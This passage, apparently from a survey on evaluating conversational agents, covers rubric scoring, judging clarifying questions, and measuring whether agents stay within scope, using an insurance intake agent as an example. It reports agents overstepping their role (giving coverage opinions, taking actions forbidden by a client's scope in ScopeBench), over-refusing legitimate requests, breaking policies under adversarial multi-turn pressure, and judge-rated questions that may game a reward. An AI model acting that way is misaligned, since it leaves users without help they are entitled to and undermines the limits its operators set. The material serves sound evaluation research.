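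Scales can record degrees of quality, but models often use them badly. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to favour one rating, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals. As a result, many texts received the same score. To separate them, the researchers multiplied each possible rating by the probability that the model assigned to it and added up the results. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 3, 0.2 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5, the score is 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they ran it 20 times and estimated the probabilities from how often it gave each rating.

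Verbal labels may work better than numerical ratings. Biyani and colleagues scored the same statements twice, once with numbers and once on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Accuracy was 58% with the numbers and 70% with the verbal scale, but this comparison also used only 50 conversations.

With yes-or-no criteria, a judge doesn't have to decide what a 3 means. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 synthetic single-turn chats with known labels. It matched the label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. On four criteria with graded levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly in only 38–58% of cases, but was within one level in 85–93%. This doesn't prove that yes-or-no criteria are inherently more reliable, because a judge has fewer ways to miss when there are only two options, and factual accuracy may be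 easier to judge than naturalness. In practice, yes-or-no criteria help because a developer can see exactly which requirement the agent failed. A scale for "faithfulness of the summary" can often be split into several such requirements, for example that the summary attributes the June date to the neighbour and that it includes the customer's own account.

Comparing two answers directly can reveal differences too small to show up in separate scores. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. Nine agents form 36 pairs. A comparison also doesn't show the insurer whether the better agent is good enough to deploy, because both may have promised coverage. Conversations with a customer who responds to what the agent says soon diverge, so the judge may be comparing how two agents handled different situations.

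### Adding up the points

A common way to combine yes-or-no verdicts is to give each criterion a weight, with negative weights for faults. The score is

score = max(0, Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub> / *W*<sub>+</sub>),

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of criterion *i*, *v*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the conversation meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *W*<sub>+</sub> is the sum of the positive weights alone. A conversation that earns every positive point and incurs no penalty scores 1, and the score can't fall below 0. *Autorubric* uses this formula for rubrics that contain positive weights. If a rubric has only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls as the penalties accumulate.

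The insurer might give the intake conversation the following rubric, with weights chosen by its adjusters.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to find out who has inspected the pipe | 4 | No | 0 |
| The agent asks what the water damaged | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The agent asks whether the water is off | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The agent asks for photographs or other evidence | 1 | Yes | 1 |
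| The agent acknowledges the customer's worry about cost | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| The summary presents the June date as the neighbour's opinion | 3 | No | 0 |
| The summary includes the customer's statement that the pipe burst last weekend | 3 | No | 0 |
| The agent gives a view on whether the policy covers the loss | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 16. The agent earns 6 points and loses 4, so its score is 2/16, or 12.5%.

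Now suppose the judge couldn't see the claim record and answered "cannot assess" for both criteria about the summary. If the evaluator leaves these criteria out, only 10 positive points remain, and the score rises to 20% because the agent's worst work no longer counts. If the evaluator scores them as zero, the score stays at 12.5%.

The score also depends on the denominator. Gong and colleagues write that they divide by the sum of the positive weights, but their printed formula divides by the sum of all the weights. The printed formula would give the intake conversation a score of 2/12, or about 17%.

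The floor at zero hides differences between very bad conversations. If the penalty for discussing coverage were 8, the intake agent would total −2 points and score 0, the same as an agent that asked nothing and then promised a payment.

Experts can choose the weights directly, or an evaluator can infer them from overall marks. Rao and Callison-Burch took a set of chemistry exam answers whose criteria came without weights and found the weights that best reproduced teaching assistants' marks. The inferred weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. An insurer could fit weights in the same way to its adjusters' overall marks on some transcripts, though adjusters will probably be less consistent than people following an exam marking scheme.

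The evaluator then has to combine scores from many conversations. *Prosa* counts the "yes" verdicts across the whole benchmark and divides by the total number of criteria, so a case with sixteen criteria counts twice as much as a case with eight. Averaging the case scores would give every case the same weight.

### Why some faults need a gate

Two better versions of the intake agent could both score 75%. One asks about everything in the rubric and writes a faithful summary, but still tells the customer "you should be covered", so it scores (16 − 4)/16. The other says nothing about coverage but fails to ask about an inspection, so it scores 12/16. The adjuster can repair the second agent's omission with a phone call, but the first agent has told a customer something that the insurer may have to contradict, and many insurers would refuse to deploy that agent.

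A weighted average lets good conduct offset bad, but some faults are too serious to offset. A participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues distinguished criteria that an output can fail from those where "this must absolutely pass". An evaluator can treat each criterion of the second kind as a gate, which sets the score to zero if the conversation fails it.

Exact tests make good gates because their results don't depend on interpretation. A judge that sees only the messages and a draft of the summary could award all 16 points even if the database holds no claim. To correct for this, the evaluator can multiply the rubric score by 1 if the record exists and by 0 if it doesn't, as tau-bench does with its two checks.

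No exact test can reliably catch the remark about coverage, so that gate depends on the judge's verdict. One mistaken verdict then fails an entire conversation, so the insurer might want a person to confirm each failure. A penalty equal to the total of the positive weights, here 16, has the same effect as a gate, because no agent that discusses coverage could score above 0.

Averaging scores over conversations can hide even a gate failure. An otherwise perfect agent that promises coverage in one conversation out of twenty still averages 95%. The evaluator should therefore report the number of gate failures next to the average.

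### When quality and success rank agents differently

*ToolTurns*, from November 2026, shows how much the choice of criteria and weights can matter. It has 2,620 problems, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups. In one, a simulated user asks when "a big game" is, and the agent has to find out that the user means a Lakers game in October. Nine models attempted every problem. A model judge rated each dialogue on correctness (weighted 0.30), consistency, relevance and efficiency (0.20 each), and adaptability (0.10). The same judge separately decided whether the agent had fully met each request, after an exact check that fails a request only if the tools returned nothing but placeholder text. That check decided only 20 of 70,740 requests, so nearly all the success verdicts came from the judge.

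The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of dialogues. If its failures had been independent, it would have done so in about 34%, so the failures were somewhat concentrated in particular dialogues.

The quality scores ranked the models very differently from the success rates. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest weighted quality score, 0.817, but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. GLM-5.2 was second in success and seventh in quality. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between quality and success was only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

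A tidy dialogue can earn a high quality score without giving the user what they asked for. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any agent, which helped its efficiency score. In one dialogue it scored 0.925 for quality despite failing all three requests. The weights allow this kind of result, since an agent that scored 0 for correctness and full marks for everything else would still get 0.70.

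The stated weights are also a poor guide to which aspect most affects the ranking. Correctness has the largest weight, but the nine models' average correctness scores differed by at most 0.16, while their efficiency scores differed by up to 0.26. After weighting, the largest gap between two models was about 0.053 for efficiency and 0.047 for correctness. An evaluator who wants correctness to matter most has to check how much the scores vary as well as how they are weighted.

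GPT-OSS, the model that judged both success and quality, was also one of the nine agents. Human annotators agreed with it more closely on success than on quality, which is a reason to trust the success ranking more. But the correlation of 0.23 compares two sets of verdicts from the same model, so it does not establish that the success rate is correct and the quality score is wrong.

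## How can the quality of an agent's questions be measured?

A rubric can penalise the intake agent for never asking who had inspected the pipe, but only because an adjuster knew beforehand that the question mattered. Researchers looking for more general measures test what information an agent obtains, grade the questions themselves, or calculate how useful an answer would be.

An agent that interviews someone must repeatedly decide whether to ask anything, what to ask about, how to word the question, and when to stop. It can get each of these decisions wrong in two opposite ways.

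| Decision | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask | Guessing the cause of the leak | Asking for the policy number again |
| What to ask about | Missing the fact that decides the claim | Collecting details that no adjuster will use |
| How to word it | "Can you tell me more?" | "So the pipe burst suddenly, didn't it?" |
| When to stop | Filing the claim while two start dates conflict | Carrying on when no answer could affect the claim |

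Counting an agent's questions doesn't show whether it asks good ones. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models simulated office tasks and let them ask for clarification at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, far more often than Claude, but succeeded in only 3% of them, compared with Claude's 11%. It also asked more specific questions, such as whether to use financial-year or calendar-year data. The models differ in other abilities too, so these results don't show that the questions did any harm.

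### Planting a gap

In the most common method, the test's designer takes a complete task and either removes a detail or adds one that contradicts it. The agent gets this altered version. A simulated user, which has the original, reveals the missing detail only if the agent asks. A judge then records which of the missing or contradictory details the agent asked about.

For the intake agent, the complete version might state that a plumber came on Sunday and found a split pipe. The simulated customer would open with the burst pipe, pass on the neighbour's opinion, and mention the plumber only if the agent asked a suitable question. If the customer volunteered the plumber's visit, the test could not show whether the agent would have asked about it.

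Measuring the quality of an agent's questions requires a definition of a suitable question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) lists the gaps planted in its tasks, each with a description, the exact answer and a varied set of questions that should elicit that answer. A model judge compares the agent's question with these entries. When the judge was checked against human labels, 97% of the matches it accepted were correct, and it accepted 91% of the questions it should have. If the judge misses too many valid questions on a task, the designers add more phrasings.

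### Right answers the agent never asked for

Somasekharan and colleagues planted gaps in 1,142 scientific requests on fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. About half the requests have missing information and half have contradictions. They altered each request by hand, and other experts checked the result. The agent may ask one question per turn and has 11 turns, enough to address up to ten gaps and then write a final specification of the task. If it asks about something the complete request doesn't cover, the simulated user tells it to make a reasonable assumption.

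The judge decides whether the final specification fixes every planted gap, whether it preserves what the user wanted, and whether the agent settled every gap with the user. A specification that passes the first two checks counts as a final resolution. If it passes all three, it also counts as a resolution grounded in the conversation. Suppose a user wants to simulate water flowing past a cylinder but leaves out the Reynolds number, which determines the type of flow. An agent that silently picks the right value produces a correct specification, but the user doesn't know it made a choice and can't correct it next time.

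GPT-5.2 was the best of five models at recovering missing information, with an overall grounded rate of 52.7%. (The abstract gives this figure for fluid mechanics, but the detailed results give 28.5% for that field.) Contradictions were easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 82.7% of them through dialogue. They are probably easier because both halves of a contradiction are in the request, while an agent has to know the field to notice a missing detail. The intake conversation contains a contradiction between "last weekend" and June, so the agent failed at what should have been the easier task.

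Reporting final and grounded resolution separately can change which model looks better. On fluid mechanics requests with missing information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 on final resolution, 49.7% to 43.0%, but was slightly behind on grounded resolution, 25.2% to 28.5%. In the extreme case, differential equations requests with contradictions, Claude produced a correct specification 31.5% of the time but never raised the contradiction with the user.

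The grounded rate is the more interesting measure but the less reliable one. In 80 cases that people also graded, the main judge matched the human verdict 87.5% of the time on final resolution but only 71.2% on grounding. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.64 for final resolution and 0.47 for grounding. A three-point difference between two models' grounded rates therefore means little. The judge was much better at the simpler task of estimating the share of gaps the agent had raised, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human scores.

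### Needs the user hasn't mentioned

An interviewer can spot a contradiction by reading carefully, but often also has to discover needs that the user hasn't thought to mention. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 101 website plans. For each site, annotators wrote a complete specification and a short opening request that kept the main functions but left out the details. This left 632 unstated requirements, about six per site, concerning how users interact with the site, what content it shows, and its visual style. The simulated client answers questions but volunteers nothing, and the interview lasts at most 20 turns.

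The main score is coverage, the share of unstated requirements that the agent uncovers. Another score rewards asking the useful questions early. If *h*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when question *i* reaches a new requirement and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

early-asking score = Σ [*h*<sub>i</sub> / log<sub>2</sub>(*i* + 1)] / *B*,

where *B* is the sum the agent would have got if all its questions had hit new requirements until none were left. A hit on the first question earns 1 point, on the second 0.63 and on the fourth 0.43. Suppose the insurer plants two facts, that a plumber came and that he kept the broken pipe. An agent that obtains them with its first and fourth questions scores 0.88, and one that needs its fourth and fifth questions scores 0.50.

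This score is easy to misread on its own, so evaluators need to report coverage next to it. *B* counts no more questions than the agent asked, so an agent that asks one useful question and then stops scores a perfect 1. Once the agent has asked as many questions as there are requirements, useless questions after its last hit don't lower the score.

Coverage was low for all seven models. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the requirements, including nearly half of those about interaction and content but only 1% of those about style. GPT-5.2 seemed to continue for too long. It used an average of 19.98 of the 20 available turns but covered only 13%. When it could reason before each question, it stopped after about eight turns and still covered 11%, so the other twelve turns had added very little coverage.

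Jin and colleagues checked both the simulated client and the judge against 33 interviews in which people had played the client. Agreement between the simulated client and the people on whether to disclose a requirement had a kappa of about 0.73, and agreement between the judge and experts on whether a question was relevant was about the same. The judge marked no irrelevant questions as relevant, but missed about 9% of the relevant ones. The interviews were about a salon and a ski resort, which are not among the 101 sites.

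The scores depend on the instructions as much as on the model. In a follow-up, *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 covered 13% of the requirements with the plain instructions. It covered 39% with a three-sentence prompt from an earlier interviewing chatbot, 52% with a prompt that warned it about common interviewing mistakes, and 69% when it followed a map of topics. So a low score doesn't prove that a model can't interview.

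The 69% should also be read with caution. The researchers built the map from other website plans in the same collection, and its top-level headings were interaction, content and style, the same three categories the test uses. Coverage of style rose from under 1% to 55%. An agent with that map has been told where the gaps are likely to be. Insurers know which facts decide a claim, so an insurer could reasonably give its agent such a map, but the resulting score wouldn't show how the agent copes with an unusual claim.

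### Measuring needless questions

Coverage alone favours an agent that asks about everything. The usual correction is to measure precision as well, meaning the share of the agent's questions that reach a planted gap. Coverage is then called recall. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026), a study of agents that help people to write instructions for coding tools, combines the two in a score called AskF1. An F1 score is normally

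F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Adding a final round of questions to the assistant raised its recall and lowered its precision, as one would expect.

Precision (the share of an agent's questions that are on target) and recall (the share of gaps it asks about) are each misleading alone. In Somasekharan and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 100% precision on differential equations with missing details but raised only 18.4% of the gaps. In materials science, GPT-5.2 raised 91.4% of the gaps, but about a third of its questions were off target.

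F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the insurer. Suppose there are two planted facts. An agent that asks one question and obtains one fact has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%. An agent that asks ten questions and obtains both facts has a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 33%. Most adjusters would prefer the second interview, provided the customer completed it.

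*PACT* (2026), which concerns household-style assistance by robots, penalises questions by dividing accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.9/1.5, or 0.60. One that is right 70% of the time and never asks scores 0.70. That may be fair when a mistake means fetching the wrong cup, but the same formula would also reward guessing on a claim worth thousands of dollars.

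Planted-gap tests don't usually measure whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions, because every request has a gap. To test this, the designer has to include some complete requests too. *CLEAT* (2026) measures how often an agent asks a question when a request is vague, and separately how often it correctly decides whether to ask across both vague and complete requests. Its own agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague requests and decided correctly in 84.0% of all cases. Other agents that asked about vague requests equally often varied widely in how often they decided correctly, presumably because some of them also questioned users whose requests were complete.

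An agent can also ask the right question and then fail to use the answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) therefore looks at the points where an agent asked something, and reports both the share where the question was right and the share where the question was right and the agent then made progress. The difference matters for the intake agent, which received the neighbour's remark without asking and did nothing useful with it.

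### Grading the questions themselves

Planted gaps reveal little about how well questions are worded, so a grader has to read the questions to judge that. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) adapts a checklist that software engineering teachers use for student interviewers. Each item describes a mistake, such as asking an overly long question, leaving out a necessary one, or finishing without a summary. The grader rates from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the mistake occurred.

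The chatbot used GPT-4o, prompted with either a long set of interviewing guidelines or the three-sentence version that Jin and colleagues later borrowed. Students played the owner of a salon or the manager of a ski resort in 33 interviews, then filled in the checklist. They disagreed that a mistake had occurred in 64% of their ratings for the long prompt and 59% for the short one. Both results were about the same as those of trained human students in an earlier study.

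The researchers also counted how many of the 8 or 12 requirements in each scenario the chatbot obtained. It did better with the short prompt, obtaining 61% in full and another 13% in part. The difference between the prompts was not significant, but it suggests that an interview with fewer visible mistakes doesn't necessarily obtain more requirements. Two reviewers agreed on each verdict through discussion, and the paper gives no figure for how often they initially disagreed. They also read only the summary at the end of each interview, so a good question didn't count if the chatbot left out the answer.

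A checklist for human interviewers can miss a chatbot's faults. Early versions of the chatbot overwhelmed people with several questions at once, and the checklist had no item for this. Korn and colleagues added an instruction to ask one question at a time, or two if they concerned the same topic. The intake agent's question "What did the water damage, and have you been able to shut it off?" is borderline by that standard, and Somasekharan and colleagues' instructions would forbid it.

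Korn and colleagues also sorted every question by how much it depended on the conversation. There were four types: questions that would suit any interview, standard questions with a project name inserted, follow-ups to an answer, and questions that introduced a new idea. With the short prompt, 44% were follow-ups and 15% introduced ideas, for example by asking whether the salon wanted appointment reminders or a loyalty scheme. These questions made the chatbot seem attentive, but they sometimes steered the interview, since a client may say yes to a loyalty scheme without ever having wanted one. The risk is greater in an insurance interview, where "Did it burst suddenly?" suggests the answer that gets the claim paid.

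*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) automates the grading of an agent's questions. One model, the agent, clarifies vague questions about a supply chain, another plays the user, and a third judges the dialogue using the user's true question. The judge decides whether the agent detected the ambiguity. It also rates the agent's questions from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity and completeness, taking a point off completeness for each necessary item they omit. Over 200 dialogues, the agent averaged 4.48 for relevance and 4.15 for completeness, and it arrived at the user's true question 87% of the time.

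Many of the failures occurred because the agent stopped asking questions too soon. For example, when the agent asked which month the user meant, the simulated user might answer "the upcoming summer month", and the agent sometimes accepted this even though it could mean June, July or August. A judge that rated only each question's relevance would have missed this failure, because the question about the month was relevant.

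There is little evidence that this judge is accurate. One author rated 50 dialogues for completeness, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those ratings. The correlation could be that high even if the judge consistently scored a point too high. Nobody checked the judge's relevance and clarity ratings, which are more subjective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, filled all three roles, so the judge's criteria for what needed clarifying may have matched the agent's.

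The larger worry is that graders reward questions that merely sound thoughtful. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to ask better questions, using a judge's ratings as the reward. The judge assessed whether a question was relevant, clear, specific, connected to the conversation and helpful to the task. The reward didn't penalise needless questions, which the paper acknowledges could encourage long or repetitive ones. Questions did get longer during training, but the success rate rose from 26% to 46% and conversations became shorter. An evaluator who saw only the judge's ratings couldn't have known whether the training had improved these results or just produced long, repetitive questions.

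Clarifying questions can mislead people in a similar way. In the experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 participants assessed answers from a language model, some of which contained an error. When the model had asked clarifying questions, participants agreed with the erroneous passage 66% of the time, compared with 57% when it hadn't, and they reported fewer of the errors. The questions seem to have made the model look careful, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to measure whether an agent's questions were useful.

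### How much would the answer tell you?

Evaluators can also score a question by how much uncertainty its answer should remove, without asking anyone's opinion. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) explains that the uncertainty, or entropy, of *N* equally likely possibilities is log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

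Suppose eight causes of the kitchen leak are equally likely, so the entropy is 3 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four leaves four causes whatever the answer, which is 2 bits. It gains 1 bit. A question that singles out one cause leaves nothing uncertain if the answer is yes, but seven causes, or 2.81 bits, if it is no. The expected gain is

3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits.

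This matches the common experience that narrowing things down works better than guessing. Later questions have less uncertainty left to remove, so *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) divides each question's gain by the entropy remaining before it is asked. Here, the four-four question removes a third of the uncertainty. If only two causes were left, a question that separated them would also gain 1 bit, but would remove all the remaining uncertainty.

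Information gain works well as a measure of question quality in guessing games. *GuessingGame* (2025) had one model identify a hidden object by questioning another. When the questions' information gain was one standard deviation higher, the expected length of the game was 43% lower. But the only goal of such a game is to identify the object, so any information that narrows the possibilities is useful.

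An insurer only needs to know whether the policy covers the cause. Suppose four of the eight causes are sudden and covered, and the other four are gradual and not covered. Two of each kind affect the hot pipe and two the cold. Asking "Was it the hot pipe?" splits the causes four and four and gains a full bit of information about the cause, but the odds that the claim is valid are still even, so the adjuster would do the same thing after either answer.

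### What would the answer be worth?

Decision theory has a measure for this. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from having the answer, minus the cost of asking. *Value of Information* (2026), which takes the idea from work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961, applies it to conversational agents. For a question *q*,

value(*q*) = Σ<sub>y</sub> *P*(*y*) × max<sub>a</sub> *U*(*a* | *y*) − max<sub>a</sub> *U*(*a*) − *c*.

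Here *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, and *U*(*a* | *y*) is the expected benefit of action *a* once the answer is known. The next term is the benefit of the best action without asking, and *c* is the cost of the question. The agent asks the question with the highest positive value. If no question has a positive value, it stops asking and acts. This single rule covers whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop, but it doesn't help with wording.

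To apply it to the burst pipe, suppose a wrong decision in either direction costs $4,000. The adjuster can decide now, with an even chance of being wrong and an expected cost of $2,000, or send an inspector for $300 and be certain. Sending the inspector is clearly better. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that a plumber has already seen the pipe, and that getting a conclusive report from the plumber costs $20. If the agent asks about this, the expected cost falls to

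0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $300 = $132.

The improvement is $168. If asking takes $2 worth of the customer's time and patience, the question is worth $166. The question about the hot pipe is worth −$2, because the inspector has to come whatever the answer is.

If plumbers are equally likely to visit whatever the cause, the answer to "Has a plumber seen the pipe?" gives no information about the cause, so the question's expected information gain is zero. Yet it is by far the better question, because it shows the adjuster a cheaper way to find the cause. A score based on one-step information gain would wrongly rank it below the other question.

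*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) explains that the value of a question equals its expected information gain when asking has no drawbacks and the only aim is to reduce uncertainty. These conditions hold in a guessing game but hardly ever in an insurance claim.

The result depends heavily on how the organisation makes its decisions. If the insurer sends an inspector to every water claim, the plumber's visit saves it nothing, and by this measure the agent was right not to ask. The calculation also needs numbers that are hard to get, since my figures of 60% and $4,000 would have to come from past claims.

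### Which method to use

All three methods need somebody to decide in advance what matters, which causes different problems for each. A planted-gap test gives the clearest evidence, because the agent either obtained the plumber's report or didn't. But it rewards only questions about gaps that its designer foresaw. An agent would get a lower precision score for asking whether the customer's children were sleeping in a damp room. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* partly addresses this by labelling some questions as useful reminders and leaving them out of the precision score.

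A judge can give credit for a good question that nobody planned for, and it is the only one of the three methods that can assess wording. It is also the most likely to overrate questions that only sound good, so it should at least have the hidden facts as a reference, as Zhao and colleagues' judge did.

Information measures need a list of possibilities and a prediction of how the user will answer, which are available in games but rarely in real conversations. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) justifies its diagnostic system's questions in terms of information gain, but the system scores how many required topics it has covered, because it has no model of the likely answers. *CLAIM* (2026) works without a list of possibilities. It has several models answer the user's request before and after a simulated clarification, groups the answers by meaning and measures how far the spread has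 narrowed. A narrower spread shows that the models agree more, but they could agree on the wrong answer.

For the intake agent, I would start with the claims on which adjusters had to phone the customer back. Each call identifies a fact that the first interview missed and that an adjuster needed enough to call about, so these facts make good planted gaps. The cost of the delay gives a rough weight for each. The insurer should also include some reports that were complete from the start, to catch needless questions, and have an adjuster read any question that matches no planted gap before counting it as a mistake.

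## How can one measure whether an agent stays within its scope?

Evaluators need two rates to measure whether an agent stays within its scope. The overstepping rate is the share of tempting situations in which the agent does something its role forbids. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it declines. The intake agent overstepped when it said "you should be covered", because its instructions forbid any view on coverage. But a test that counted only forbidden remarks would give a perfect score to an agent that refused to discuss the claim at all. The test needs both tempting situations and legitimate requests, because neither rate can be calculated from the other.

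An agent can overstep or over-refuse at three boundaries: the subjects it may discuss, the instructions it must keep following, and the actions it has authority to take.

| Boundary | Overstepping | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Predicting that the insurer will pay | Declining to say who decides about payment |
| Instructions | Returning to long messages after the customer asked for short ones | Keeping messages short after the customer asks for more detail |
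| Actions | Booking a plumber nobody asked for | Asking again for permission to send a report after "Yes please" |

How often an agent accepts requests it should refuse doesn't predict how often it refuses requests it should accept. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot. The rank correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was −0.10. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions, compared with an average of 11.9%. The study concerns harm rather than the limits of a role, but an agent can make the same two errors about its role.

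Recognising a refusal also takes some judgment. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), code first confirms that the agent took no forbidden action and left the database in a safe state. A model judge then decides whether the agent explicitly refused. Neither confusion nor a bare transfer to a human counts as a refusal. The judge agreed with human annotators 95% of the time on 100 conversations. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a judge separates justified refusals from needless ones when fixed policy checks are inconclusive.

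### Which subjects may the agent discuss?

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave each model 21 narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Every agent received written instructions on what it could and couldn't answer. It then faced 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects such as astronomy and law. A language model also rewrote the exam questions to look as if they belonged to the agent's job, without changing what they asked.

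The score combines the percentage of legitimate questions the agent accepts with the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. It uses the same formula as F1, so it is low whenever either number is low. An agent that refuses everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. Some of the results for English were as follows.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
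|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

The twelve open-weight models in the main comparison scored between 24 and 80. Mistral's model performed best, although it refused to help more than a quarter of the users it should have helped.

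Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after each user message, telling the model to focus on its original instructions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. With the same reminder in Chinese, Mistral's model refused almost every off-topic question, but its acceptance rate for legitimate ones fell from 75% to 30%. Both results would look like improvements if an evaluator measured only refusals.

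Answering one off-topic question can also make an agent more likely to answer others. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered a disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions in the next turn dropped from 99.6% to 53%. Gemma-3's rate hardly changed. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would miss this effect.

All these models are more than a year old and two of them already scored 97, so the test would probably barely distinguish today's best models. A question about astronomy is also an easy case for an insurance agent. The customer's question about payment is harder because it concerns the claim the agent is there to record, so an insurer would have to write its own forbidden questions close to the agent's legitimate work.

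### Does the agent keep following its instructions?

In *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) compared how well models comply with policies in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. They had a model write 300 policies for business assistants in 30 industries, and kept 1,100 prohibitions that a grader could check from the conversation alone. For example, an assistant on a learning platform might be forbidden to edit students' essays. They then gave the policies to six models as standing instructions.

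When a user asked for something prohibited in a single message, the models clearly broke the policy in 0.2–3.9% of replies. When two to four permitted requests came first, the range was 0.1–7.9%, and five of the six models did no worse than in the single-message test. The rates rose sharply, to 25–84%, only when another model planned the conversation to provoke a violation, with up to seven turns and five strategies for each prohibition.

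Those last figures count a prohibition as broken if any of the five strategies worked. If the strategies succeeded independently and equally often, 25% would mean a success rate of about 6% for each strategy, and 84% would mean about 31%. That is still a large increase, but it comes from deliberate pressure with five strategies, which a worried customer with a broken pipe would not apply, and it is weak evidence about the effect of conversation length.

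The measured violation rate also depends on the cut-off. The judge rated replies from 1, for full adherence, to 5, for an explicit violation, and only 5s count as violations in the figures above. Counting 4s as well raised the single-message rate for Llama-3.1 (8B) from 3.9% to 12.4%. "You should be covered" might well get a 4, because "should" makes it less than a promise, so the published rate would exclude it. The judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators on a sample of 26 replies. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test over-refusal.

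In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested much longer conversations without trying to trick the agent. They extracted 1,446 constraints on style and format from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. A simulated user stated one or more constraints and then asked everyday questions for 50 turns. A model judge checked every reply against the constraints in force.

With a single constraint, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. The paper's headline figure of more than 11% appears to be the fall for the best of the eleven models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average fall was 38% when the user gave three constraints at the start and 63% when the user added them one at a time. When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its original level and then declined again, often faster than before. This suggests that distance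 from the instruction matters more than the conversation's total length. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found drift within eight rounds. It also describes a proposed explanation, that the original instructions carry less weight as other text accumulates.

Two differences may explain why ordinary conversation did much less harm in the first study than in *SEQUOR*. Conversations in the first study had at most five turns, and its prohibitions mattered only when a user asked for something forbidden, whereas a ban on pronouns applies to every sentence the agent writes. The intake agent's rule about coverage is more like the first study's prohibitions, so the falls in *SEQUOR* probably overstate the risk for a five-turn interview. They are more relevant to an instruction such as "ask one question at a time".

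*SEQUOR* has no measure of over-refusal either. Its judge checks only whether a reply satisfies the constraints, so a useless answer without pronouns passes.

### Actions: when success proves a violation

Tool calls leave a record, which makes some unauthorised actions easier to detect than forbidden remarks. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in 30 simulated security tasks, in which a client asks an agent to check a system for a weakness. The agent has to find a secret string, but it can't do so without taking an action that the client's stated scope forbids.

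In one task, the agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary member of staff and checks whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket but may not change who owns it. It can open the ticket only by breaking that rule, so an agent that returns the secret in the ticket has overstepped. A short script can prove this by comparing strings.

An agent's failure on a restricted task doesn't show that it stayed within its scope, because it may have lacked the skill to finish, or crossed the boundary and still found nothing. To measure skill separately, Caldwell and colleagues also ran every task without restrictions. They gave the transcripts of failed restricted runs to a model judge, which had to cite any forbidden action and the clause it broke.

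Eight models produced 1,440 restricted runs.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent returned the secret, which proves a violation | 227 |
| Judge flagged a violation, and the secret appears in the transcript | 46 |
| Judge flagged a violation, and the secret does not appear | 285 |
| No violation found | 882 |

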